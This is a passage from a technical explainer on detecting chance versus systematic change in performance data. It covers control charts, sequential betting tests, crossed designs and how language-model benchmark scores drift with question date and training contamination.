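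Other parts are overstated. Deming wrote that statistical significance provides no knowledge and no basis for action, which is hard to reconcile with his own view that a randomised trial can establish a real difference between two treatments. Kerridge and Kerridge call the uncertainty about future conditions "unknown and unknowable" and believe it is usually about ten times as large as the uncertainty from sampling. They offer no measurements for the ratio, and they concede that the physical sciences may be an exception. This uncertainty probably varies a great deal, and it may have been quite small for the iron ore railway.

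The strength of a conditional calculation depends on how much is known about the condition, so Deming's claim doesn't imply that every such calculation is weak. A microbiologist who has seen resistance develop against similar drugs can put a rough probability on it for a new one, and people can later check such judgements against what happened. The calculation then relies on more than the trial, which is consistent with Deming's claim because he expected experts in the subject to supply the missing knowledge.

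Sometimes a decision doesn't need that probability, because one can calculate how large a change would reverse it. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe a general measure of this kind, which is close to 0 if only a very large shift would reverse a conclusion and close to 1 if a tiny one would. For the conclusion that drug A cures more than half of its patients, based on a cure rate of 91%, the measure is 2 × √(0.91 × 0.09) = 0.57. This number is hard to interpret by itself, so they suggest comparing it with the shifts found between real data sets, such as national surveys.

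It is often more natural to measure change against the amount that would alter a particular decision. For example, drug A might be better than drug B as long as fewer than 20% of infections resist drug A. If 5% resist it now, the hospital can ask a microbiologist whether the share is likely to reach 20% before the next review, and have a laboratory test a sample of infections in the meantime.

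## How to tell a chance difference from a systematic one

A hospital that tests its infections for resistance every few months will find a slightly different percentage of resistant infections each time, and it has to decide which differences to act on. If it compares percentages from two random samples, the standard error of the difference is enough to judge whether chance could explain the change. It needs other methods when the result is more complicated than a percentage, or when new cases keep arriving and it wants to check them all.

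### Simulating the no-change case

Drawing two samples from the same population on a computer can show how far apart they can lie by chance. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana et al., 2026) does this with survey answers. The paper's benchmark tests whether language models can tell how opinions in a country have changed. It contains 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, each showing how people answered the same question in an earlier and a later year.

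Saha and her co-authors measure the gap between two years with the normalised Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For a question with K equally spaced answers it is

W = (|F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + … + |F₁(K − 1) − F₂(K − 1)|) / (K − 1),

where F(j) is the share of people who chose one of the first j answers. W is 0 if the two years are identical and 1 if everybody moved from one end of the scale to the other. One of the questions asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule was a good way to govern the country.

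| | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 23.1% | 70.1% |
| 2018 | 13.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |

The cumulative shares are 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9% in 1996 and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2% in 2018. They differ by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, an average of 25.2, so W is 0.25. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so someone who compared only the most common answers would have seen no change. The opposite happened in the United States, where people said in 1987 and 1992 how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs. The most common answer changed from "not very strong" to "strong", but W was only 0.024.

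Chance errors in a difference between two percentages average out to zero, but a distance can't be negative, so two samples from the same population will nearly always show some distance. To estimate how much distance chance produces, Saha and colleagues treated the older year's answers as the true shares in an unchanged population. They simulated drawing two independent samples of 500 people from it and calculated the distance between them, 200 times for each pair. The median distance was 0.016, and the 95th percentile, which chance exceeds one time in twenty, was typically 0.034. With samples of 500, the American gap of 0.024 would therefore be well within the range of chance, while the Bangladeshi gap is about seven times the typical 95th percentile.

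All 2,218 pairs with a distance of 0.10 or more exceeded their own 95th percentile, as did 90.1% of the 5,535 pairs between 0.03 and 0.10. Together, these make up about 7,200 of the 10,360 pairs. If opinion had stayed the same everywhere, only about 520 pairs would be expected to exceed their 95th percentile.

Saha and colleagues call their noise estimates conservative because 500 respondents was the minimum and most surveys had more. With 1,500 people in each sample, the typical 95th percentile would fall from 0.034 to about 0.020. But the surveys weight their respondents to match the national population, while the simulation counts everyone equally, and unequal weights reduce precision. Three people with weights of 1, 1 and 2 give about as much precision as 2.7 people with equal weights, since (1 + 1 + 2)² / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.7. The simulation also covers only sampling error. If a survey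 moved from doorstep interviews to the internet between the two years, the distance could be large without anyone changing their mind.

Simulation works for any measure a computer can calculate, provided it repeats everything the analyst did. If the analyst noticed a result because it was the best of twenty, each simulated run must also produce twenty results and pick the best.

### Control charts

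For results that arrive every month, the usual tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. It plots the results in order around a centre line, with limits three standard errors above and below it. Suppose a diagnostic test has averaged 90% accuracy and a hospital checks 400 cases a month. The standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points, so the limits are 85.5% and 94.5%.

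A stable process rarely produces a point outside these limits, only about once in 370 months if the points follow a normal curve. Wheeler, Davis and Brilli (2018) say in *The Aggregate Point Rule for Identifying Shifts on P Charts* that more than 99% of points usually fall inside, though the exact share depends on the type of chart. The hospital's chance of a false alarm in a year is about 3%, compared with 46% for twelve independent tests at the 5% level.

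A point outside the limits is therefore good evidence of something other than chance. *The I′-chart* calls this special cause variation, as opposed to the common cause variation inherent in a stable process. The chart doesn't identify the cause, so the hospital has to investigate. A month could fall below 85.5% because its patients were sicker or because a clerk entered results in the wrong column.

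A chart with so few false alarms also misses moderate changes. A fall from 91% to 86% would not trigger an alarm, because 86% is just inside the limits. If the true rate drops from 90% to 88% and stays there, the monthly rate will fall below the lower limit in only about one month in 18, so the hospital will wait a year and a half on average for an alarm.

Many users therefore also look for long runs on one side of the centre line. *Sense and sensibility* gives an example in which thirteen points in a row below the line reveal a sustained, moderate shift. In a stable process, each month is about as likely to be above the line as below it, so the probability that thirteen given consecutive months all fall below it is less than 1 in 8,000. However, each additional rule adds false alarms.

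Slow drift can go almost undetected on a chart if someone keeps updating the centre line. Suppose the test loses two points of accuracy a year, and the hospital recalculates the line every month from the previous twelve results. The newest result will be about 1.1 points below the line on average, which is less than one standard error. There will be an alarm in at most about one month in 70, and it will look like an isolated accident. If the line stayed fixed at 90%, the average result would drop below the lower limit after two and a quarter years.

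Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million cases a month, the limits would be 89.91% and 90.09%, and changes in a real hospital's mix of patients are enough to push the result outside them almost every month. In the largest supply-chain data set that Eck and colleagues monitored, with 13.5 million records in each sample, a gap of 0.05 percentage points between two cumulative distributions was enough to be statistically significant. Since even harmless shifts were highly significant, they also reported the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 if two distributions do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. Unlike a p-value, it does not become more extreme just because there are more records.

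Some real changes are harmless and expected. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a model that identifies animals in photographs. The model was trained on pictures from both day and night, so any batch of night pictures differs from its training data, and a test for equality would raise an alarm every night. The paper recommends letting users name such a context, here the time of day, and receive an alarm only for differences that it does not explain.

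### Tests that allow a check after every case

If a diagnostic test starts to fail, the hospital wants to know before the end of the month. But an ordinary significance test, repeated after every new case, will eventually give a false alarm, because the result fluctuates and at some point crosses the threshold by chance. Sequential tests solve this problem. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) construct one as a betting game. They designed it to test whether a model treats two groups of people differently, but it can also compare two periods if the old cases are still available.

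A sceptic who suspects that accuracy has fallen starts with one dollar. Before each round she chooses a stake λ, the fraction of her money that she will risk. She then draws one old case and one new case at random and scores each 1 if the diagnostic test gets it right and 0 if it does not. The round multiplies her money by

1 + λ × (old score − new score).

With a stake of 0.2, she gains 20% when the test is right on the old case and wrong on the new one, and loses 20% when it is the other way round. If the two scores are equal, she keeps what she has.

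| Round | Old case | New case | Multiply by | Her money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1.0 | $1.00 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0.8 | $0.96 |
| 4 | right | wrong | 1.2 | $1.15 |
| 5 | right | wrong | 1.2 | $1.38 |

The sceptic reports a change if her money ever reaches $20. If accuracy is still 91%, a win and a loss each have a probability of 0.91 × 0.09, or about 8%, so the game is fair and the average amount of money stays at one dollar however long people play. If many sceptics play and each stops on reaching $20, their average is still one dollar. Nobody can have less than nothing, so at most one in twenty of them can have $20. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if she checks her money after every round and plays forever. This is Ville's inequality. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is 1/α dollars.

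If accuracy has fallen from 91% to 86%, she wins in 12.7% of rounds (0.91 × 0.14) and loses in 7.7% (0.09 × 0.86). Because her money grows by multiplication, it is easiest to follow its logarithm, which rises on average by

0.127 × ln 1.2 + 0.077 × ln 0.8 = 0.006

per round. To reach $20 it has to rise by ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 500 rounds on average, though the number varies widely. An ordinary test that looks only once, and only for a fall, also needs about 500 cases in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting this one. Constant checking costs little here.

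This works only if she chooses a sensible stake. If she risked half her money each time, the average change in the logarithm would be slightly negative, and she would tend to go broke even though the decline is real. She also loses money with a fixed stake when there is no change. After 1,000 rounds without a change, a sceptic who always stakes a fifth of her money will typically have about four cents left, and she will take about twice as long to detect a later fall to 86%.

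Chugg and colleagues therefore let the stake depend on the previous rounds. It starts at zero, grows if one side keeps winning, and becomes negative if the new cases do better. The sceptic may use everything she has seen so far but must choose the stake before seeing the next pair. With this rule, halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it, apart from a logarithmic factor. Chugg and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, a change that begins late takes no longer to detect than one present from the start.

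In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeating an ordinary test on each new batch without correction made false alarms far more common than intended. Halving the significance threshold with every batch made false alarms rarer, but the test then usually took longer than the betting game to find a real difference.

Given enough rounds, even a trivial change will make the sceptic rich. If the hospital does not care about a fall of up to two points, she can subtract 0.02 from the difference in scores:

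1 + λ × (old score − new score − 0.02).

As long as λ is positive, the game now favours her only if accuracy has fallen by more than two points. This also means that a very large sample no longer turns a harmless change into an alarm.

Many monitoring programs compare a moving window of recent cases with the training data after each new case. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that each of these tests shares almost all of its data with the previous one, so the usual thresholds do not give the expected false alarm rate. In their experiments, false alarms were orders of magnitude rarer than the nominal limit. Such a detector is also slower to detect real changes than its users would want. One remedy is to simulate the no-change case on the training data and set the threshold from the results.

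### Locating a change with a crossed design

A statistical test can show that two results really differ without showing what changed. Suppose a company's old model scored 90 on last year's data and its new model scores 86 on this year's data. The new model may be worse, or this year's data may be harder. To find out, the company can run both models on both sets of data.

| | Old data | New data |
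|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 80 |
| New model | 92 | 86 |

The new model scored higher than the old one on both sets, by 2 points on the old data and 6 on the new. The score fell from 90 for the old model on the old data to 86 for the new model on the new data because the new data are harder. The old model scored 10 points lower on them than on the old data, and the new model scored 6 points lower.

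The four-point fall can be divided between the data and the model in more than one way. Changing the data first gives −10 points for the data and +6 for the model, while changing the model first gives −6 for the data and +2 for the model. The split depends on the order because the new model loses less from the change of data than the old one does, perhaps because its developers trained it on more recent cases.

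The same design works for anything one can try in both periods. The malaria trials in Malawi tested two drugs in each of two years, although the researchers did not plan them that way. Between 1990 and 2005, chloroquine's success rate rose while SP's fell, so healthier children could not explain both changes. A laboratory that has changed its scoring rules can likewise rescore its old cases under the new rules, if it kept the cases as well as the totals.

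Chance still has to be ruled out for each comparison in the table. If both models answer the same cases, an unusually difficult batch hurts both of them, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each data set has 400 cases, and on the new data the new model corrects 10% of the cases but gets another 4% wrong that the old model got right. The standard error of its six-point lead is

√((0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06²) / 400) = 1.8 points,

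compared with 2.6 if each model had its own sample. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a lead of more than three standard errors. On the old data, if the corresponding shares are 5% and 3%, the two-point lead has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be luck.

### When nobody knows the outcomes yet

A music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave has to wait to check its predictions, for 37 days in the case Leest and colleagues studied. Until then, the service has only the subscribers' recorded features and older cases with known outcomes. In experiments from October 2026, Leest and colleagues tested two ways of estimating a model's current performance from this information.

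Reweighting works as it did for drug A. It assumes that subscribers with the same recorded features are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones so that the total distance between matched records is as small as possible, then gives each new record the outcome of its match. It assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not.

Leest and colleagues simulated a change in behaviour by including more subscribers who rarely listened, and a failed database join by setting the recorded activity to zero in a random half of the records. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who do leave with the share of all leavers the model identifies. The table shows the average error of each estimate over 30 repetitions.

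| | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, and worse than no adjustment when it did not. After the failed join, reweighting treated active subscribers with a recorded activity of zero as inactive and likely to leave. After the change in behaviour, optimal transport kept the old outcomes, although the less active subscribers were more likely to leave. When both changes happened together, the best estimate came from assuming that nothing had changed, possibly because the two changes' effects on the score partly cancelled out.

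Because both changes lower the recorded activity, Leest and colleagues use a log that shows which joins failed. They reproduce the failure in the old cases, then reweight those cases by the features it did not affect. For faults that left data missing, this method had an average F1 error of 0.068 on the streaming data, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.157 for optimal transport. For the same kind of fault in loan default data, it did slightly worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.034 compared with 0.029. The researchers also gave the method the correct faults, which a company would have to find for itself.

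In a twelve-week demonstration, the combined method missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. The researchers could not establish why, but the faults they had introduced were not responsible.

Cobb and Van Looveren point out that unlabelled data contain no sign of a change in outcomes if the features keep the same distribution. This would happen with drug A if nobody tested for resistance. It can therefore be worth obtaining some outcomes early. For example, a bank could investigate a random sample of the transactions that its fraud model approved last week, instead of waiting for customers to complain.

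### When a test finds no change

Early samples of this kind are usually small, and a small sample can easily miss a serious decline. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 91% to 86%, and a hospital compares 100 cases from each year. The standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so a test at the usual 5% level will detect the fall only about one time in five. The chance of detecting it rises to 60% with 400 cases a year and 94% with 1,000. A result of "no significant difference" from 100 cases is therefore likely whether or not accuracy has fallen.

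If a test is right in 90 of 100 cases in each of two years, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 8.3 percentage points to a rise of 8.3.

To show that accuracy has stayed stable, a hospital has to decide in advance how large a change it could tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin, much as in a non-inferiority trial. With a margin of two points in either direction and an accuracy of about 90%, this requires more than 1,700 cases from each year, even if the two results are identical.

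## What happens when AI systems are tested on newer data

A language model, an AI system that produces text, normally does not change after its developer finishes training it. If the same model answers 78% of last year's questions correctly and 70% of this year's, either the drop is due to chance or the newer questions are harder for it; the model has not got worse. Both explanations are more complicated than they are for a diagnostic test, because a language model answers with some randomness and may have read last year's answers during training.

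### Two sources of chance in an AI score

A doctor can't give the same patient the same infection twice, but a tester can put the same question to a language model as often as she likes. The answers often differ. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. The two variances add up:

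total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of all possible questions and a 50% chance on the other half, so its true accuracy is 70%. The prediction variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The data variance is 0.2² = 0.04, because the model's accuracy on each kind of question is 20 points from its overall accuracy. They add up to 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3, the same variance as for any other test with 70% accuracy.

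With 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. If the tester asks each question ten times and averages the results, the prediction variance drops to 0.017 and the standard error to 2.4 points. More repetition can't bring the standard error below 2.0 points, because the sample still has only 100 questions.

A tester can also remove the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word, but the data noise remains. In Wang's example, two models without any randomness get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. A different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, since each count has a standard deviation of about five.

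The crossed design compares two models more precisely by giving them the same questions, and repeated attempts increase the precision further. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model had its own set of problems, two models with accuracies near 50% would have to differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. If both are given the same problems and the tester averages many attempts, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. But a tester who wants to know whether one model does worse on this year's questions than on older ones has to use two different sets, and so can't get most of this added precision.

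AI search engines vary even more, because they look up web pages before answering and those pages can change. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same queries to three of them once a day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals, when the pages had little time to change. In one sample of 200 queries about running gear, one website received 9.5% of the citations and another 6.0%. This 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points, judging by the widths of the two websites' confidence intervals, so chance could plausibly explain it. Sielinski works for a company that measures such citations, but this calculation does not depend on that.

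### How web text changes

Language models learn mostly from web pages. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) began by examining whether these pages change over time, using three large collections of filtered web text that start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of subjects and the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech moved further from their 2013 values almost every year.

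They also turned the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each year's average had moved from the 2013 average. Such a distance is hard to interpret by itself, so they compared it with the distances between the collections. The drift within a single collection was roughly as large as the distance between two of the collections in 2013, even though different teams had filtered those two differently.

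Part of the drift comes from a change in how the pages were collected. The mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organisation that gathers the pages, began to cover more websites. The number of sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. AI-written text may have sped up recent changes, but it can't explain the earlier ones, because its estimated share was flat until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

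To see whether the drift matters to a language model, Thomas and his co-authors trained a separate small model on each year of each collection and tested it on every year. Each had 411 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They measured the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of text. Some years may be harder to predict for any model, so they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

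excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where s is the training year and t the test year. This extends the crossed design to a dozen years or so.

The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened. Models trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one also did worse than models trained on the later year and tested on the earlier one. This is probably because people keep writing about past events but cannot write about future ones. Anyone who uses a model on new text faces the harder of these two cases. The effect may be smaller for commercial models, which learn from many years of text at once.

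### Scores from different years

A model's score on a task can rise or fall with the date of the questions. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in 2026, on questions they had sorted by year. StreamingQA contains questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, which the model has to answer without looking the articles up. SCIDOCA contains paragraphs from scientific papers published between 2012 and 2025 with the citations missing, and the model has to work out which paper belongs in each gap.

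Both models did better on newer questions in StreamingQA and worse on newer papers in SCIDOCA. The study does not explain why. The web may contain more text about recent news, which would help on StreamingQA. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses among all the papers cited in the article, so the task would get harder if reference lists grew longer.

In both data sets, older scores were worse predictors. Thomas and colleagues used the score from one year to predict the score in a later year and recorded the error. They called the time between the two years the evaluation age. The average error rose with each year of evaluation age, whether scores were rising or falling.

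They then repeated this with 19 open models, which anyone can download, on 12 dated data sets. The models came from four families released in 2024 and 2025 and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Six of them reason at length before they answer and are versions of other models in the group. The tasks included classifying patents, matching court decisions to the cases they cite, and naming the cause of a software vulnerability. Some of the data sets reached back to 2006 or earlier, and the largest had more than two million examples.

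Errors grew with evaluation age here too, and the largest errors grew most. As the age rose from one month to 48, the 90th percentile of the error (the level that nine out of ten forecasts stay below) increased by about 2.5 points. Scores did not suddenly become useless at any age.

A model's score can change even if the model is not out of date. In the health insurance study, Ji and colleagues therefore compared old and new models on the same year's patients instead of following one model's score from year to year. If newer questions are harder for every model, retraining will not restore the old score, but the old score is still a bad forecast of how the model will do on those questions.

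### The latest score and the all-years average

Developers usually publish one average for a whole test, even if its questions span many years. Thomas and colleagues compared this average, calculated from all earlier periods, with other ways of predicting the next score. The simplest alternative was to repeat the latest score. They also tried a straight trend line, exponential smoothing (which averages past scores but gives older ones less weight) and Chronos-2, a model trained to continue any kind of number series.

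The table shows the average error in points on a 100-point scale. LiveCodeBench is a separate test that uses programming problems from contests between May 2023 and April 2025.

| Forecast | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Trend line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
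| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Forecasting with the latest score instead of the all-years average reduces the error by 35% for yearly scores, 20% for monthly scores and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. The first two reductions are only about 1.1 and 0.4 points. Either forecast is accurate enough to tell whether a model gets roughly 60% or 80% of patents right.

Chance probably explains why smoothing helps with monthly scores but not with yearly ones. Several of the data sets have 10,000 examples a year, so the standard error of a yearly score is at most half a point. StreamingQA has only about 108 questions in an average month, so the standard error can reach nearly 5 points. A forecast based on a single month includes all of that month's error.

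LiveCodeBench has even fewer questions, about 44 a month. For a model that solves half of them, two months' scores will differ by about 8.5 points on average even if nothing has changed. That is as large as the average error of the latest score, so much of this error may be due to chance. Chance doesn't explain why the error is so much larger for older scores. When Thomas and colleagues gave each family of related models equal weight, the error rose from 8.2 points at an evaluation age of one month to 18.7 at twelve months.

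The 45.1% reduction is less certain than a comparison of 28 models might suggest, because all the models answered the same problems and the forecasts cover only 12 target months. A run of unusually hard contests would lower every model's score at once. Leaving out one month at a time gave reductions between 41.5% and 49.3%, so no single month is responsible for the result. With 32 randomly chosen problems from each month, the average reduction was 36.6%.

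### Choosing between models

A company that uses the scores to choose a model cares more about the models' ranking than their exact scores. Thomas and colleagues took every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 models and checked how often each forecast picked the one that did best in the next period. With yearly scores, both the latest score and Chronos-2 picked the best model more often than the all-years average did. They also roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best model.

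The all-years average failed most clearly on a data set in which models sort scientific preprints into 172 subject categories. It ranked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct first in all 11 target years, although Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Llama had been ahead on the older papers, which had enough weight in the average to keep it in first place.

With monthly scores, however, picking models by their latest score worked less well than picking them by their average over all months, even though the latest score was a more accurate forecast of the next month's score. Suppose models A and B will score 70 and 68 next month. Forecasts of 76 and 74 are both six points too high but correctly rank A first. Forecasts of 69 and 70 are much closer but wrongly rank B first.

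Thomas and colleagues therefore split each forecast error into a shared part, which is the average error of all 19 models on the same data set in the same month and can't affect their order, and a remainder for each model. Removing the shared part cut the latest monthly score's advantage over the average from 19.8% to 3.3%, while the advantage of Chronos-2 fell only from 38.2% to 23.3%. So the latest month mostly improved the forecast of how hard the questions would be for all the models.

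This explains why the latest month helps so little in choosing a model, but it doesn't fully explain why using it makes the choice worse. A single month probably has enough random error to put models with similar performance in the wrong order, while a long average keeps them in the right order.

How quickly scores become useless for choosing between models also depends on the subject. In another experiment, the team chose between models trained on all earlier web text and models trained only on the last five years of it. Picking by the latest yearly score gave the model that would do better the next year in 97% of cases. With five-year-old scores, the success rate fell to 51% on general web text, which is about chance, but the rate hardly fell on medical abstracts and scientific preprints.

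### Questions the model may have seen in training

Many test questions are public, so a model may have read them, with the answers, during training. If it has memorised answers from before its training cutoff (the date of the latest text it learned from), its score will drop on later questions even if they are no harder. This could make old scores look like poor forecasts of new ones even if the world has not changed.

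The problem affects the study by Thomas and colleagues because they tested recent models on old questions as if the years were passing in order. In several data sets, even the "future" years came before the models were trained. They examined the effect of training cutoffs on LiveCodeBench. When they predicted only months after each model's cutoff, using the latest score reduced the error by 49.4%. When the earlier scores also had to come from after the cutoff, the reduction was 39.0%. The 39.0% figure is the most relevant to someone deploying a model, who will use the model only on questions that did not exist when it was trained.

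Another check used only questions from before the models' training cutoff. Two Gemma 3 models, whose training data end in August 2024, used an image and a title to judge whether Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019 were true or fake. Older scores were again worse predictors of later performance. A sudden loss of memorised answers can't explain this, though the models may still have seen more text from some of those years than from others.

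Researchers often check for memorisation by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that this comparison can wrongly suggest memorisation. The study had five leading models forecast events and counted only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's training data is more informative about events shortly after its cutoff than about events a year later, and this legitimate advantage can produce the same drop in scores as memorisation.

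Adding more questions would not show how much of a score difference comes from memorisation. If a model scores 90% on questions from before its cutoff and 80% on later ones, memorisation may account for all ten points or for none. Equal scores don't rule out memorisation either, because the older questions may have been harder and memorised answers may have made up the difference. Even slight memorisation can distort a score. If a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens, the squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09, a quarter of what it was.

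Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden change exactly at the cutoff, assuming that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorisation stops at once. Another option is to compare the model with one that has a different cutoff but whose knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. They tested these ideas by training two copies of one model on the same text, except that only one copy's text revealed the outcomes of past events. That copy's advantage over the crowd's forecasts, measured in squared error, fell by 0.052 between the 90 days before the chosen cutoff and the 90 days after it, compared with 0.012 for the other copy.

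On LiveCodeBench, the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each dropped by 9 to 10 points at their own cutoffs, relative to models with later cutoffs. Neither model had a significant drop at the other dates tested. Memorisation therefore probably explains part of the decline among older models, though not the 39.0% reduction that remains when every score comes from after the cutoff.

Whether scores fall after a model's training cutoff can also depend on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 problems based on mathematics and physics papers with known publication dates. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. But when models had to fill in words removed from the abstracts of such papers, most scores fell after the cutoff, by up to about 5 points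 when a language model judged the answers. The decline on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model rewrote its problems. Training on a paper may help a model complete the paper's sentences without helping it solve a new problem based on that paper, so a stable score does not prove that the source was absent from the training data.

### When to drop old results

Old results add questions but also add evaluation age. How many months should a tester average if she wants to predict next month's accuracy? Suppose the test has n new questions a month and accuracy p is falling steadily by d a month. By next month, the latest result will be one month old, the one before it two months old, and so on. The average age of the last k results is then (k + 1)/2 months, and their average is too high by d(k + 1)/2. They contain nk questions, so the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/(nk). As in the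 calculation for drug A, the expected squared error is the squared shift plus the sampling variance:

expected squared error = (d(k + 1)/2)² + p(1 − p)/(nk).

With 100 questions a month, 70% accuracy and a drift of one point a month, an estimate of next month's accuracy based on the latest month alone is shifted by 1 point and has a standard error of 4.6 points. Its root-mean-square error (the square root of the expected squared error) is √(1² + 4.6²) = 4.7 points. Pooling the latest three months reduces this error to √(2² + 2.6²) = 3.3 points, but pooling twelve months increases it to √(6.5² + 1.3²) = 6.6 points.

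| Months averaged | Error from drift | RMS error, 100 questions a month | 1,000 a month | 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 point | 4.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points | 3.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 6.6 points | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |

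With 10,000 questions a month, it is best to use the latest month alone, because its sampling error is already small and any older month only adds drift. Under these assumptions, adding a second month helps only with fewer than about 840 questions a month. If accuracy is not drifting, it is best to use all twelve months, since their average then has an error of only 1.3 points.

If the decline is steady, the tester can predict accuracy better by fitting a trend line. With 100 questions a month, a line through the last twelve results predicts the next month's accuracy with a typical error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the best average. But if the decline has stopped and accuracy has been flat all year, the line's error is still 2.8 points, more than twice that of the twelve-month average. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, trend lines predicted monthly results better than the latest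 score did, but yearly results clearly worse. Past scores can't guarantee that a trend will continue.

### Choosing the window from the data

In practice, testers do not know how much the data have drifted. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) describes a method that uses the scores themselves to choose how many recent periods to average. If an average over many periods differs from one over fewer, more recent periods by more than chance would explain, the longer average probably includes outdated results.

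The method first calculates an allowance for chance for each window, which is 2.45 standard errors in the experiments. It then compares the window's average with that of every shorter window and subtracts both windows' allowances from the difference. The largest remainder is the window's estimated drift, or zero if all remainders are negative. The method chooses the window with the smallest sum of allowance and estimated drift.

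Suppose a model's accuracy was about 85% until six months ago, when it dropped to about 70%. The tester has 400 questions a month and considers four time windows.

| Window | Average score | Allowance for chance | Estimated drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 5.6 points | 0 | 5.6 points |
| 3 months | 71% | 3.2 points | 0 | 3.2 points |
| 6 months | 70% | 2.3 points | 0 | 2.3 points |
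| 12 months | 77.5% | 1.5 points | 3.7 points | 5.2 points |

The twelve-month average is 7.5 points higher than the six-month average. Chance could explain up to 3.8 of those points, which leaves at least 3.7 unexplained, so the method selects six months. This roughly identifies when the drop occurred, even though the method uses no prior information about a drop.

The full method tries every window and would pick about eight months here. The eight-month average is 73.75%, nearly 4 points too high, but the method can't distinguish a gap this small from chance. Han and colleagues prove only that, with high probability, the error is at most three times the smallest achievable sum of the true drift and the allowance. Their proof also requires somewhat larger allowances than they used in their experiments.

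When the drift per period has a known upper limit, the best window length scales as that limit to the power −2/3. If the limit is one-eighth as large, the window should be about four times as long. Han and colleagues show that their method achieves the same order of accuracy even when the limit is unknown.

The method can also compare two models by applying the same steps to the difference between their errors on each question, which may give a much longer window. Suppose model A is always two percentage points more accurate than model B, both lose a point a month, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. With 100 questions a month, A scores higher about two-thirds of the time in the latest month's results, compared with about 94% of the time over twelve months. The tester should then use the last three months to predict A's accuracy and the whole year to choose between A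 and B. This fits the finding that the latest monthly scores improved forecasts but not choices. With more than two models, the method compares them in pairs and the better model in each pair advances, as in a knockout tournament.

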